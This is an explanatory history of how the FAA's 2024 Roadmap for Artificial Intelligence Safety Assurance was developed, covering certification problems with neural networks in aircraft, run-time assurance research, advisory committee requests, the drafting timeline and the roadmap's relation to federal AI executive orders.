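# How the FAA's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance Came to Be Written and Released

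## The certification problem and the FAA's earlier machine-learning research

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a 31-page plan for showing that aircraft systems built with machine learning are safe. Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets its behavior from example data instead of an engineer's step-by-step design. The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control in the United States. David Boulter, its associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024. The document describes an approach and a program of work but changes no regulation.

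The roadmap has seven principles: work within the existing aviation system, focus on safety, avoid personifying AI, differentiate between learned and learning AI, proceed incrementally, begin with lower-risk uses, and draw on industry consensus standards. The planned work falls into five areas: collaboration, FAA workforce readiness, assuring the safety of AI, using AI to improve safety, and research.

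### How airborne software wins approval

Certification is the FAA's formal finding that an aircraft design meets its safety rules. For onboard equipment, the rules require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures create no unacceptable hazard, but they let the designer choose the technique. Safety assurance covers all the activities and evidence that justify this finding. For software, most of that assurance depends on a chain of requirements.

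For an aid that guides a light aircraft to a runway, the aircraft-level requirement might be that the pilot receives correct guidance on final approach. Engineers derive a system requirement from it, for instance that the displayed sideways error stays within a few meters of the true one. They break that down into requirements for each component, and then into requirements detailed enough to write code from, so that each piece of code can be traced to a requirement. At every step they explain why the lower requirements, taken together, satisfy the one above. They then test the components, the system and finally the whole aircraft.

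How much of this work a developer must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. A safety assessment classifies failures as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect, and assigns each component a matching design assurance level, from A for the most severe to E. The level determines how rigorously the developer must apply DO-178C, the industry standard normally used to show that airborne software meets its requirements.

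The FAA also demands more evidence for airliners than for small or experimental aircraft, a principle it calls the safety continuum. It wrote that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could lead to loss of control. The roadmap therefore directs companies to try AI first on small drones and experimental aircraft.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The landing aid could use a neural network to find the runway in its camera picture. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training on labeled images sets the multipliers in those units, called weights. Engineers can still write the upper part of the chain of requirements, from the aircraft and system requirements down to the requirement that the component locate the runway to a given accuracy.

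At the next step down, nobody can derive the value of a particular weight from the accuracy requirement or show by reasoning that thousands of weights together satisfy it. In the FAA's description, the trained network itself takes the place of the low-level requirements. Programmers write ordinary code to run the network, and they can trace that code to the network's definition but not to the requirements above it.

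A few lines of code make the break concrete. Trung Pham, in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (2023), a set of slides from April of that year, printed a short program for running a network. Pham holds the FAA's senior specialist post for machine learning. For each unit, the program is meant to multiply every output *x* of the previous layer by a weight *w*, add up the products, and pass the sum through a fixed function *f*:

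*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

Suppose a unit in a neural network has inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 0.8 and −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, so a test that returns 0.34 confirms that the code does the arithmetic correctly. If the second weight were +0.3, the correct sum would be 0.46, and code that returned 0.46 would also pass. If one of those weights made the network place the runway twenty meters from its actual position, comparing the code with the network's definition would not reveal the error.

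The program on the slide contains an error. Its innermost line looks up the previous layer's outputs using the unit counter instead of the layer number, so the printed code would not compute the formula. A DO-178C review is meant to catch such mistakes by comparing the code with the formula, but reviewers have no formula for checking the weights. Pham concluded that the standard can verify only that the code represents the network's algorithm, not that the network's configuration fits the training data or that the parameters satisfy the functional requirements. It also cannot enforce protection of the code and parameter values.

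Structural coverage, a second safeguard in DO-178C, also becomes ineffective. Testers measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests have exercised, because untouched code may hide unintended functions. In a program like Pham's, a single input runs every line, whatever the weights. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, concludes more generally that nothing in a learned component's source code traces to design intent. It adds that structural coverage cannot guarantee the absence of unintended functions, and that mathematical proof cannot yet do so either.

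The FAA agreed, writing in its *Technical Discipline* entry on machine learning that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." It still expected its existing regulations to suffice for a network that stays fixed in service, since they require only that the function work and that its failures be tolerable. It saw the gap in the guidance on what evidence an applicant should provide.

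Everything so far concerns what the FAA calls learned AI, which finishes training before use and stays static in operation. Each retrained version goes through safety assurance again. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so no one can qualify every version of it. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA thought this might require new regulations, for example for recurrent certification. The FAA gave learning AI a lower priority and left it to research.

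### Three properties in place of a trace

The FAA had started looking for another basis for approval in December 2015, when it sponsored a workshop of invited specialists from industry and government. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document that the FAA helped to pay for, gives the history and the result. The group settled on three properties that should together justify approving any product:

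- Intent: the recorded intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- Correctness: the product does what that record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

None of the three properties depends on tracing each line of code to a requirement, which explains their appeal for neural networks. Reactions at the first public presentation, in Texas in September 2016, still ranged from enthusiasm to fury. The harder problem was how to decide whether a product has the properties. The group tried criteria for inspecting the product directly and criteria for judging the developer's process, but European case studies completed in 2018 found deficiencies in both. The group then turned to explicit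 written arguments, in which an applicant explains why it believes the product has each property. Wasson and Holloway (2022) wrote a guide to writing these arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, again with some FAA funding.

Holloway acknowledged that the whole scheme depends on the assumption that the three properties are sufficient, and that nobody had yet demonstrated this conclusively. Innocuity, which the FAA called the largest challenge for AI, poses a further difficulty for neural networks. In conventional software, an engineer can identify a block of code that doesn't correspond to any requirement and examine it. In a neural network, the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behavior, so there is no surplus part to inspect.

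FAA-sponsored work led by GE Aerospace has since tried the written arguments on networks. The researchers began with a level D application, where failure has minor consequences, and judged that their arguments sufficiently considered all its safety risks. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) took on a much harder case, a hypothetical level A system in which networks use images from three cameras to help align an aircraft's nose with the runway's center line after touchdown. The arguments cover only networks trained on labeled examples. The team found the approach promising but still in need of work before it would be robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

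### Guarding a system that nobody can fully check

Run-time assurance guards against what a neural network might do without explaining how the network works. A monitor follows the system in operation and switches to a trusted backup when the system's behavior leaves set limits. The monitor, switch and backup need the full rigor of conventional assurance, but the complex function being monitored needs less. NASA developed such an architecture for small drones between 2015 and 2017. According to NASA slides, the FAA was delighted with the work, and a working group turned the concept into an industry standard published in October 2017. The later edition, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), includes a machine-learning autopilot among its examples.

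The research that the FAA itself pointed to, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), is a case study done on paper with joint NASA and FAA funding. The researchers planned the approval of flight controls for a concept electric vertical-takeoff aircraft from Uber's air-taxi venture, once by conventional methods and once with a monitor supervising the automatic landing function. The conventional plan needed 880 software activities under DO-178C and a companion standard, and the plan with the monitor needed 848, less than 4 percent fewer. At a higher level of confidence, the figures were 1,024 and 983. The reduction could be larger for updates, because a developer could revise the landing function without validating the monitor again. In one postulated scenario, the assurance activities fell by as much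 as a factor of seven.

However, a count of activities does not show how much work each one takes, and defining the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a very large task. The monitor enforces this boundary and is only as good as the boundary itself. Peterson and colleagues recognized that defining it would take substantial effort, which they had not measured, and that someone still had to find a way to validate it. That effort could easily outweigh a 4 percent saving. Their backup also assumed a highly trained pilot who could cope when the automation suddenly dropped to a lower level.

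In 2022 the FAA's outside research advisers asked it to study how run-time assurance could be certified. The FAA replied by citing the 2020 report and said it was considering detailed methods in ongoing research with Boeing. It gave no results from that research but promised to present its current output later that year. The roadmap still lists basic questions about the technique: whether the monitor's model is right, how much confidence the backup deserves, and why the aircraft shouldn't fly with the backup all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. Peterson and colleagues answered the last question by explaining that the trusted software keeps the aircraft safe but lacks the advanced capabilities that made the complex function worth having. The other two are unresolved questions about evidence, and they bring back much of the problem that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

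By April 2023 the FAA was treating the two lines of research as parts of one plan. Pham assigned intent and correctness to university researchers, who were to find efficient computational procedures for evaluating them in machine-learning systems. The FAA was to address innocuity through run-time assurance, in collaboration with other government bodies.

### Networks in the air

The FAA turned to Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight-control software, for evidence from actual flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes their joint project, which ran from September 2020 to September 2021. The project studied a landing aid whose only external sensor was a forward-looking camera. A neural network combined with a tracker detects runways in the picture, and a second network extracts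 the geometry of the chosen runway from a cropped image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and filters the result. A separate component checks that the incoming images fall within the conditions for which the performance guarantees hold.

The FAA wanted to know whether a development process could provide the evidence that the requirements chain no longer did. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. Daedalean and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, had extended the V into a W by adding a middle section in which developers manage the data, train the model and verify the training before implementing the model. The project applied the W to a real product and mapped the W's steps to the objectives of DO-178C.

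On 31 March 2021 the team flew the system on a Cessna in Florida, making eighteen approaches in two flights with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues reported that the system performed well and that they understood the cases in which it failed. When the FAA released the report in May 2022, AVweb (2022) carried the company's announcement, which added that the system had identified runways both in and outside its training data.

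Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true chance of failure could still have been as high as about 15 percent per approach, at 95 percent confidence. The W-shaped process therefore relies on a statistical argument that performance measured on one set of images will carry over to new ones. That argument applies only to the conditions the data cover, which here were hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. The system was still in its design phase, and the team described its safety analysis as limited by the project's scope. The FAA got a worked example of what evidence about data and training might look like, without having to decide how much of it would be enough.

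Machine learning had also been used in a collision-avoidance standard. Engineers designed the algorithms in the older Traffic Collision Avoidance System around particular scenarios. Its successor, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, according to the FAA. The roadmap cites ACAS X as an example of using AI to estimate risk from data but does not describe how anyone verified the resulting models. ACAS X is therefore a limited precedent for a company that wants to put a neural network on board.

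*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, a period that overlapped with the drafting of the roadmap. The abstract names no sponsor, so it is unclear whether this was an FAA study. It assessed existing verification methods together with run-time assurance, and recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That goes further than the FAA, which preferred to reuse what it already had.

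The FAA committed only modest funding to such questions. In 2022, the Aircraft Safety Subcommittee of the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC), a group of outside experts who advise the FAA on its research, reviewed the agency's 2022–2027 research plan for digital system safety. According to the FAA's published reply, the subcommittee found four activities on AI and machine learning. Two would receive their first funding in fiscal year 2024, and the other two had no funding in any year. The count covers only that plan, and the FAA had already spent money on the subject elsewhere, in the landing-guidance and run-time assurance projects. But the subcommittee agreed with the plan's statement that results were needed by fiscal 2025 or sooner, which gave the two funded activities two years at most. The subcommittee also could not tell from the four activities when companies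 might expect guidance, so it asked the FAA for a roadmap.

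## From an advisory committee's request to a finished draft, 2022 to 2024

### Two requests and two replies

The Aircraft Safety Subcommittee agreed on its request at a meeting on 1 and 2 March 2022, its first since taking on more members from industry. Its chair, Terry McVenes, was president of RTCA, the standards body that publishes DO-178C. McVenes (2022), in *Subcommittee Report*, presented the request to the full committee on 14 April. The subcommittee wanted the FAA to publish a phased roadmap showing the order in which it would release guidance on three matters:

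- certifying systems at the various design assurance levels
- certifying systems built from different types and sources of training and test data
- updating the model in an already certified system after retraining it on new data

A supplier needs to know about all three before it can plan a product. If guidance for level D comes first, the supplier can start with a simple advisory display. If the supplier expects to retrain its network every few months, it needs to know whether each new version will have to go through the whole approval again. The subcommittee suggested, as a template, the research annex of the FAA's roadmap for bringing drones into the national airspace. It also asked the FAA to keep sending staff to the AI working group run jointly by SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one.

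In a reply written before June 2022, the FAA agreed that industry needed guidance and said it was therefore already working with NASA on an "Autonomy V&V Vision 2045" with an attached roadmap. V&V stands for verification and validation, which means checking a product against its specification and the specification against what users need. The FAA said it would report on the NASA roadmap "when available," but it did not offer to publish its own roadmap for machine learning. The subcommittee wanted research results by fiscal 2025, so a vision for 2045 was also a poor match for its timeline.

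At its next meeting, on 2 and 3 August, the subcommittee thanked the FAA and rejected the substitution. It argued that AI and autonomy are different sets of technologies. An aircraft can fly itself using conventional, deterministic software with no machine learning, and a neural network can advise pilots who do all the flying. A plan for autonomy would therefore include some systems that raise no machine-learning problem and miss others that do. The subcommittee added that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because they did not know how to get it certified.

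The subcommittee then repeated its request in stronger terms, now asking the FAA to quickly produce a "detailed" roadmap that would use the safety continuum to speed up lower-risk applications. It said other regulators had issued roadmaps, but that these were "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry." It named no regulator, though EASA, which had published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, was the obvious target. McVenes (2022) took the renewed request to the full committee on 5 October in another *Subcommittee Report*.

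This time the FAA promised a detailed roadmap for the research needed to write guidance. In a reply signed by the acting administrator, Billy Nolen, it said it had recently hired a Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor in the field. Its staff were reviewing applicants' current approaches to find the gaps, and would give an update in spring 2023. The promise closely followed the wording of the formal recommendation, but it left out the three matters and set no publication date. Even so, the subcommittee's members agreed on 28 February that the replies had addressed their recommendations, according to the FAA's *2023 Spring Meeting Minutes* (2023).

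### The people and offices involved

The new advisor was Pham. His September 2024 slides, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), list his hiring in June 2022 as the first step after the committee's recommendation. He was hired two months before the August request, so it cannot have prompted his hiring. Pham presented the plan for the roadmap in February 2023, briefed the subcommittee on it that August, and presented the result a year later. He is the only person the FAA's papers show working on the roadmap from start to finish.

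Four parts of the FAA had some connection with the work:

- The Office of Aviation Safety, which Boulter headed, issued the roadmap.
- The Aircraft Certification Service, which approves aircraft designs and belongs to Boulter's office, supplied the expertise. Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, gave his unit as the service's Office of Senior Technical Experts.
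- The Policy and Innovation Division, also in the certification service, handled the neighboring policy. Its deputy director, Bruce DeCleene, explained to the subcommittee how the FAA applies the safety continuum to design approvals, the day after Pham presented his plan.
- The FAA's research organization ran REDAC. Shelley Yak, director of its William J. Hughes Technical Center, was the committee's designated federal official, and Mike Paglione was acting in that role for the subcommittee.

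It is less clear who wrote the text. Boulter is the only FAA official named in the roadmap. Pham's plan included a step for organizing a team, but neither his slides nor the minutes list its members. At an RTCA workshop on 28 November 2023, Avinash Pinto of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, presented a roadmap with a scope, priorities and principles. RTCA (2023) reported the talk under a heading that joined the FAA's roadmap to "the work being done at MITRE." The talk and its heading suggest that MITRE contributed, but they do not show that it drafted any of the final document.

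### A rollout planned for October 2023

In *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, his slides for the February 2023 meeting, Pham defined a roadmap as a work schedule for reaching a specific goal within a given time. His schedule ran from January to October 2023. It started with assessing the technology and organizing a team, continued with writing and talks with industry and foreign regulators, and ended with FAA approval and a rollout.

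The calendar that Pham gave after the event is longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Planning |
| May 2023 | Writing starts |
| September 2023 | First internal review |
| October 2023 | First industry discussion |
| January 2024 | Second internal review |
| March 2024 | Second industry discussion |
| April 2024 | Final internal review |
| June 2024 | Final draft |

The FAA was only starting to discuss the text with industry in the month set for the rollout. The final draft came eight months late, and Boulter signed it a month later. Writing and review took thirteen months instead of the roughly five planned.

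Pham gives no reason for the missed October target, and the minutes record none. A second round of review and discussion and then a final review filled the first four months of 2024, but the calendar doesn't show whether the first round had turned up problems or the original schedule was too short. President Biden's executive order on AI cannot explain the missed date, because he issued it on 30 October 2023, when the month was almost over.

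The months in the calendar are approximate. According to the FAA's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), McVenes told the full committee on 4 October that the industry workshop on the roadmap had taken place "a few weeks ago," which would put it in September. He reported good feedback and said it was great that industry had been able to comment.

### Learning from EASA, and differing from it

Pham closed his 2023 talks with a timeline titled "History of SECOND," which listed products that had followed an earlier rival: the iPod after the Diamond Rio music player, Internet Explorer after Netscape Navigator, the iPhone after the BlackBerry, and Google after Yahoo and AltaVista. The last entry was the FAA's roadmap, after EASA's. Pham concluded that being second gives a chance to learn from the first.

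The examples prove little, because he picked followers that succeeded and left out the many that failed. Late guidance also holds up every company that needs it, as the subcommittee had pointed out, whereas a late music player mainly hurts its maker. The subcommittee's complaint about vague roadmaps supports Pham's case better than the iPod does, because the FAA learned from it, before any drafting began, what readers would find useless.

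The FAA's February 2023 plan listed its starting materials, which included EASA's roadmap, two sets of EASA technical guidance, and the FAA's own report on the Overarching Properties. Pham later said that EASA's "pioneering effort" and the industry feedback on it had helped shape the FAA's roadmap. The FAA published its roadmap four years after EASA's first, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), and EASA had already issued a second edition by then.

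In April 2023, Pham drew the difference between the agencies in two diagrams. Both show the same path from system requirements through training data and machine learning to a neural network and then software. Both also list the same questions: whether the requirements are correct and verifiable; how the developer configures, preprocesses and stores the data; whether the network is correct and safe; and whether the software is traceable and contains unintended functions. The diagram labeled "EASA Approach" shows the questions as a single set. In the one labeled "FAA Approach," Pham separated a developer's side from a regulator's side and added the labels "new technology" and "existing technology." This layout suggests that he wanted developers to deal with what was new about machine learning while the FAA continued to judge the outcome by its existing methods.

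He supported this with a comparison from control engineering. A PID controller, the common device for holding something like altitude at a set value, takes a signal *x*, its accumulated total and its rate of change, multiplies each by a fixed number called a gain, and adds up the results:

*s* = −*K*ₚ*x* − *K*ᵢ∫*x* d*t* − *K*_d d*x*/d*t*

Pham placed this diagram beside an artificial neuron, which also computes a weighted sum. The comparison presents a neural network as familiar arithmetic, of a kind regulators have approved in controllers for decades. The arithmetic is the same, but an engineer can give a reason for each of the controller's three gains, which nobody can do for the weights in a trained network.

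Pham also wanted to replace the vocabulary of machine learning with ordinary engineering terms and add a lookup table to connect them with other regulators' documents. A network's "bias" became a reference signal. "Uncertainty in learning" became error, meaning the output in the training data minus the network's output. This makes the subject easier for certification engineers. But specialists often use "uncertainty" to mean how far to rely on a network's answer to an input that was not in its training data, and error on the training data does not measure that.

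EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* describes the agency's approach as "human-centric." The second edition covers ethics as well as safety. It contains an action plan, sets out the timing of guidance and expected rulemaking, and serves as a basis for discussion with stakeholders. EASA says it will amend the roadmap once a year.

The FAA left the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap, saying its authority extends only to safety. It made an exception where bias becomes a safety problem, as with a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The FAA also wrote that it avoids "human-centric language" about AI, by which it means language that describes a program as if it were a person. This is not a criticism of EASA, which uses "human-centric" to mean that people should be at the center of the technology. The FAA differs from EASA in practice by having a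 narrower scope and a stronger preference for existing rules. Both agencies want to harmonize, and Pham said the FAA's goal in working with EASA was mutual acceptance of design approvals.

### What the meetings with industry contributed

The FAA held technical exchange meetings throughout 2023 and 2024 to hear what companies wanted. It learned that aircraft and avionics designers were interested first in complex algorithms and image processing. These designers could already propose their own assurance methods for each project. This allowed new ideas, but uncertainty about which methods the FAA would accept was keeping products off the market.

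Companies and officials also met at RTCA's workshop in November 2023, which drew nearly 200 people. Many of them worried that standards writers might specify too much and stifle innovation. Pham also spoke there, and RTCA reported that he stressed the need to modify existing regulations for AI, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's plan to reuse them. RTCA was paraphrasing him, and he may have meant guidance or standards. If he did mean regulations, the FAA's position was less settled that autumn than the finished roadmap suggests.

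The best record of what participants heard at one of the FAA's own meetings comes from NASA. Natasha Neogi, a researcher at NASA's Langley center, spoke at the meeting of 5 March 2024, which fits the second industry discussion in Pham's calendar. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), she asked what counts as sufficient evidence that a machine-learning component meets its requirements.

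Neogi began her answer by saying that the same network may be safe in one system and unsafe in another, because safety is not a property of the component itself. A developer therefore has to check the component against its specification, check the assumptions about where and how it will operate, and show that the two together produce the required safety. Suppose a network finds runways reliably in daylight, and the safety case assumes that pilots will use it only then. If pilots keep it on at dusk, the network still meets its specification, but the safety argument has failed. Neogi treated such expectations about human behavior as assumptions that someone must test.

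She also explained why sampling works for metal parts but not for networks. Physical behavior is mostly continuous, so an engineer who tests a bracket at a few loads can infer how it behaves at the loads in between, but can't make the same inference from a few tests of a network. She said testing is still indispensable, but nobody clearly knows what it would mean for tests to cover a network. Simulation depends on models that may be wrong, and mathematical proof often does not scale to large systems. She wanted an explicit argument that draws on several kinds of evidence, and evaluators who also look at the organization that produced it.

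Neogi recommended starting on the ground, with uses such as searching safety reports for research. Flight systems could come next, using networks that learn only before they enter service. The first functions should have clear requirements, a way to check the answer, and a way to step in when it is wrong. She warned that deploying systems and setting standards too early could set back the entire industry. The subcommittee had asked for speed two years earlier, so the FAA now had conflicting advice on pace. Her advice to start small agreed with both the subcommittee's second request and Pham's plan, and the FAA kept that approach.

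### Where the principles came from

The FAA wrote that industry outreach and aviation experience had informed its seven principles. The 2023 slides show that some of these principles are older than the industry discussions in Pham's calendar. In February 2023 he already wanted to reuse as much of the existing framework as possible and to apply the safety continuum, which the subcommittee had asked for in August 2022. He also proposed working "bottom-up," from specific applications to general rules. These ideas became the principles of working within the aviation system, beginning with lower-risk uses, and proceeding incrementally.

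The warning against personifying AI goes back at least to April 2023. Pham ended that month's slides with the story of Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that spends 7.5 million years on the ultimate question of life and answers "42." His point was that computers crunch numbers and only mimic human intelligence. The roadmap turned this into a rule about responsibility. The FAA wrote that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because people who think of a system as a colleague may lose track of who is accountable for its mistakes, and pilots may expect it to fail in the ways a human would.

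Neither set of 2023 slides includes the distinction between learned and learning AI, the focus on safety as a principle in its own right, or the reliance on industry consensus standards. Pham's timeline did, however, include the SAE and EUROCAE groups, and the subcommittee had urged the FAA to keep working with them. The FAA must have settled on all three ideas during the drafting. It also gave less weight to the Overarching Properties, which Pham's early slides made the focus of certification. The roadmap treats them as one possible framework that the FAA is still exploring.

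The scope also grew. In February 2023, Pham's short-term goal was a roadmap for certifying machine-learning components, and he limited that year's work to it. The finished document also covers using AI to improve safety, for example by searching flight data for warning signs, checking software against its requirements, or reviewing compliance reports. The FAA explained that it had come to see this wider potential through the technical exchanges.

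Part of the idea was already in the February plan, which had a long-term goal of using AI in the FAA's own core functions, including data analysis. Pham had deliberately postponed that goal, but the meetings seem to have brought part of it forward and extended it to manufacturers and airlines. The FAA left its other internal uses of AI, such as recruiting and office work, to a separate strategy it was still developing.

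## The 2023 White House order and the roadmap's place in federal AI policy

In the foreword, Boulter placed the roadmap within the federal AI policy set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but it cannot give them new ones. This one was unusually broad, with more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, according to Harris and Jaikaran's (2024) count in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*.

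### What Biden asked of the Department of Transportation

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its transportation provision gave the Secretary of Transportation, who heads the FAA's parent department, three instructions:

- Within 30 days, direct the department's Nontraditional and Emerging Transportation Technology (NETT) Council to assess what information, technical help and guidance on AI the sector needed. The council also had to support pilot projects, judge from their results when agencies knew enough to regulate, and set up a working group across the department.
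- Within 90 days, direct the department's advisory committees to give advice on the safe and responsible use of AI. Biden named three, including the Advanced Aviation Advisory Committee but not REDAC.
- Within 180 days, direct the department's infrastructure research agency, ARPA-I, to explore the opportunities and challenges of AI and to consult the public.

The provision does not mention the FAA, aircraft certification or a roadmap. The closest item is the council's assessment of guidance needs, which did not oblige anyone to write the guidance. Biden gave the FAA no assignment as explicit as the one he gave the Department of Health and Human Services. That department had a year to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development, including principles for each phase, areas where new rules might be necessary, and the budget required.

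The order's eight general principles did not require the FAA to write the roadmap. Biden told agencies to follow them "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" when carrying out the actions in the order, and an aviation roadmap was not among those actions. In the roadmap's introduction, the FAA instead traced the document to REDAC's 2022 recommendation.

### The order came too late to be the cause

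The Aircraft Safety Subcommittee's request reached the full committee in April 2022, about 18 months before Biden signed the order at the end of October 2023. By then, Pham's plan was eight months old, and the FAA had been writing the roadmap since May and had reviewed a first draft in September.

The order may still have changed the draft, because Boulter did not sign the roadmap until nine months after Biden signed the order. The passages that cite the order must have been written in those months. Any other influence is hard to trace without the September draft for comparison. For example, the focus on safety became a separate principle only during the drafting, and it comes first in Biden's list, but an aviation safety regulator was likely to emphasize safety without the White House suggesting it.

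### What the order contributed to the text

The order appears in the foreword and takes up most of a one-page section called "National Context for Safe and Secure AI." There the FAA said its roadmap addresses "a narrow but important intersection" between national AI policy and aviation safety regulation. It also quoted Biden on the "highest urgency" of governing AI. Biden had written that the speed of AI's progress compels the United States to lead, but the FAA joined two of his sentences so that the order itself seems to do so.

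The roadmap also takes its definition of AI from the order, which it cites in a footnote. It defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Biden had taken his definition from the US Code, where Congress had enacted it as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The FAA added "estimations" to the list of outputs, which suits a network that estimates where a runway is.

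President Biden's order only partly explains the roadmap's references to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The FAA encouraged aviation companies to join standards work outside aviation and gave two examples from NIST. One was a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST had published in January 2023, before the order. The other was further standards that NIST was developing under the order. The FAA promised to use such outside standards only as far as they could fit into aviation's existing system.

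The section ends with two earlier orders, both from President Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, dealt with American leadership in AI. It covered research funding, data and computing resources, workforce development and guidance for regulating AI applications, according to *FAA AI Random Thoughts*, a set of slides from an FAA talk. It also directed NIST to plan the government's part in AI standards, according to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, dealt with the government's own use of AI and required agencies to keep inventories of that use. A footnote in the roadmap misdates this order to December 2023.

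The FAA wrote that the roadmap avoids mentioning trust in AI, because responsibility for safety lies with the designer. Yet "trust" or "trustworthy" appears four times in the main text of the one-page section on national policy, mostly in the titles of the orders and quotations from them. This suggests that the FAA added the national policy to an argument it had already framed in other terms.

### Eight principles and a narrower mandate

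In September 2024 Pham showed the principles of Biden's order and those of the roadmap on the same slide, but did not match them individually. The table compares each of the order's principles with what the roadmap contains.

| Principle in the order | Nearest content in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | The main subject, with far more on safety than on security |
| Responsible innovation, competition and collaboration | Gradual introduction and work with industry; nothing on competition |
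| Support for workers | None; the workforce plans concern the FAA's own expertise |
| Equity and civil rights | Biased data, where it makes a system unsafe |
| Protection of consumers | Safe aircraft |
| Privacy and civil liberties | None |
| Managing the government's own use of AI | Mostly left to a separate FAA strategy |
| Leadership at home and abroad | Shared methods with foreign regulators |

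The gaps follow from the FAA's view of its legal powers, stated in Pham's slides as "The FAA only has authority to regulate Safety." That is a little too strong, since Congress has also made the FAA responsible for aircraft noise standards, but it holds for most of Biden's list. The FAA can refuse to certify a cockpit system that misses runways, but it has no comparable ground for refusing a safe system because it might put copilots out of work. If flying with one fewer pilot made an accident more likely, the FAA could act on the accident risk but not on the job losses.

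The FAA treats biased training data the same way. The designer of the roadmap's pilot-health monitor must show that it works for all pilots. Suppose the monitor detects 99 percent of medical emergencies among nine tenths of pilots, but only 80 percent among the rest. If emergencies are equally common in both groups, it detects about 97 percent overall, which may look acceptable, but it misses one in five emergencies in the smaller group. The existing rule that equipment must perform its intended function is enough to make this a certification problem, without a separate fairness rule.

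The roadmap's executive summary places the ethical use of AI outside the document's scope, but then lists a principle that includes ensuring that ethical considerations, "particularly those that may affect safety, are addressed." The detailed version of that principle refers only to safety. AIN noted that the FAA offered no ethical guidance of its own but referred to Biden's order, which dealt with the subject.

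### The FAA's separate AI strategy

The FAA had a separate plan for other uses of AI, called the "FAA Artificial Intelligence Strategy." According to Pham's slides, the strategy had four goals by September 2024: innovation, workforce development, adoption and support, and governance and trustworthy AI.

The strategy was still unfinished on 3 October, when the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), an interim notice for employees and contractors, said the agency was "currently developing" it together with a governance framework. The FAA intended to align both with orders 13859, 13960, 14110 and 14091, the last of which concerned racial equity. The strategy therefore depended on White House policy much more directly than the roadmap did. Trump revoked orders 14091 and 14110 less than four months after the notice.

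The FAA does not appear to have published the strategy by December 2026. The Department of Transportation (DOT) produced a department-wide AI strategy dated 3 October 2025, the day the FAA's interim notice was due to expire. DOT's *AI Use Case Alignment* presents AI as a way to meet four draft goals: safety, infrastructure, innovation and efficiency. It is unclear whether DOT incorporated the FAA's plan into its own work or the plan stalled.

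### A certification framework for air traffic management

Another part of the FAA was working on how to approve AI for air traffic management, also on instructions from outside the agency. Section 741 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 required a research plan for certifying new technologies in the national airspace. In response, the FAA's air traffic modernization office planned with NASA to develop a certification framework for AI, test it and then work out how to introduce it.

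The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), slides for a REDAC meeting on 19 March 2024, describes the framework. ATM stands for air traffic management. The slides list Biden's order as background, at the end of a timeline of federal AI policy. The process has three phases:

1. Preliminary assessments: staff ask whether AI suits the problem at all, score its risks, assess its safety and choose a route to approval.
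2. Compliance: the developer assembles evidence for a checklist of objectives. One of them, for instance, requires it to identify and control the training data and the trained model's parameters as it would any other part of the system.
3. Approvals: the certifying authority reviews the evidence and decides.

The routes differ for newly developed software, commercial products, modified commercial products and software that already has approval. Uses that pose low risk and no safety hazard have a shorter route.

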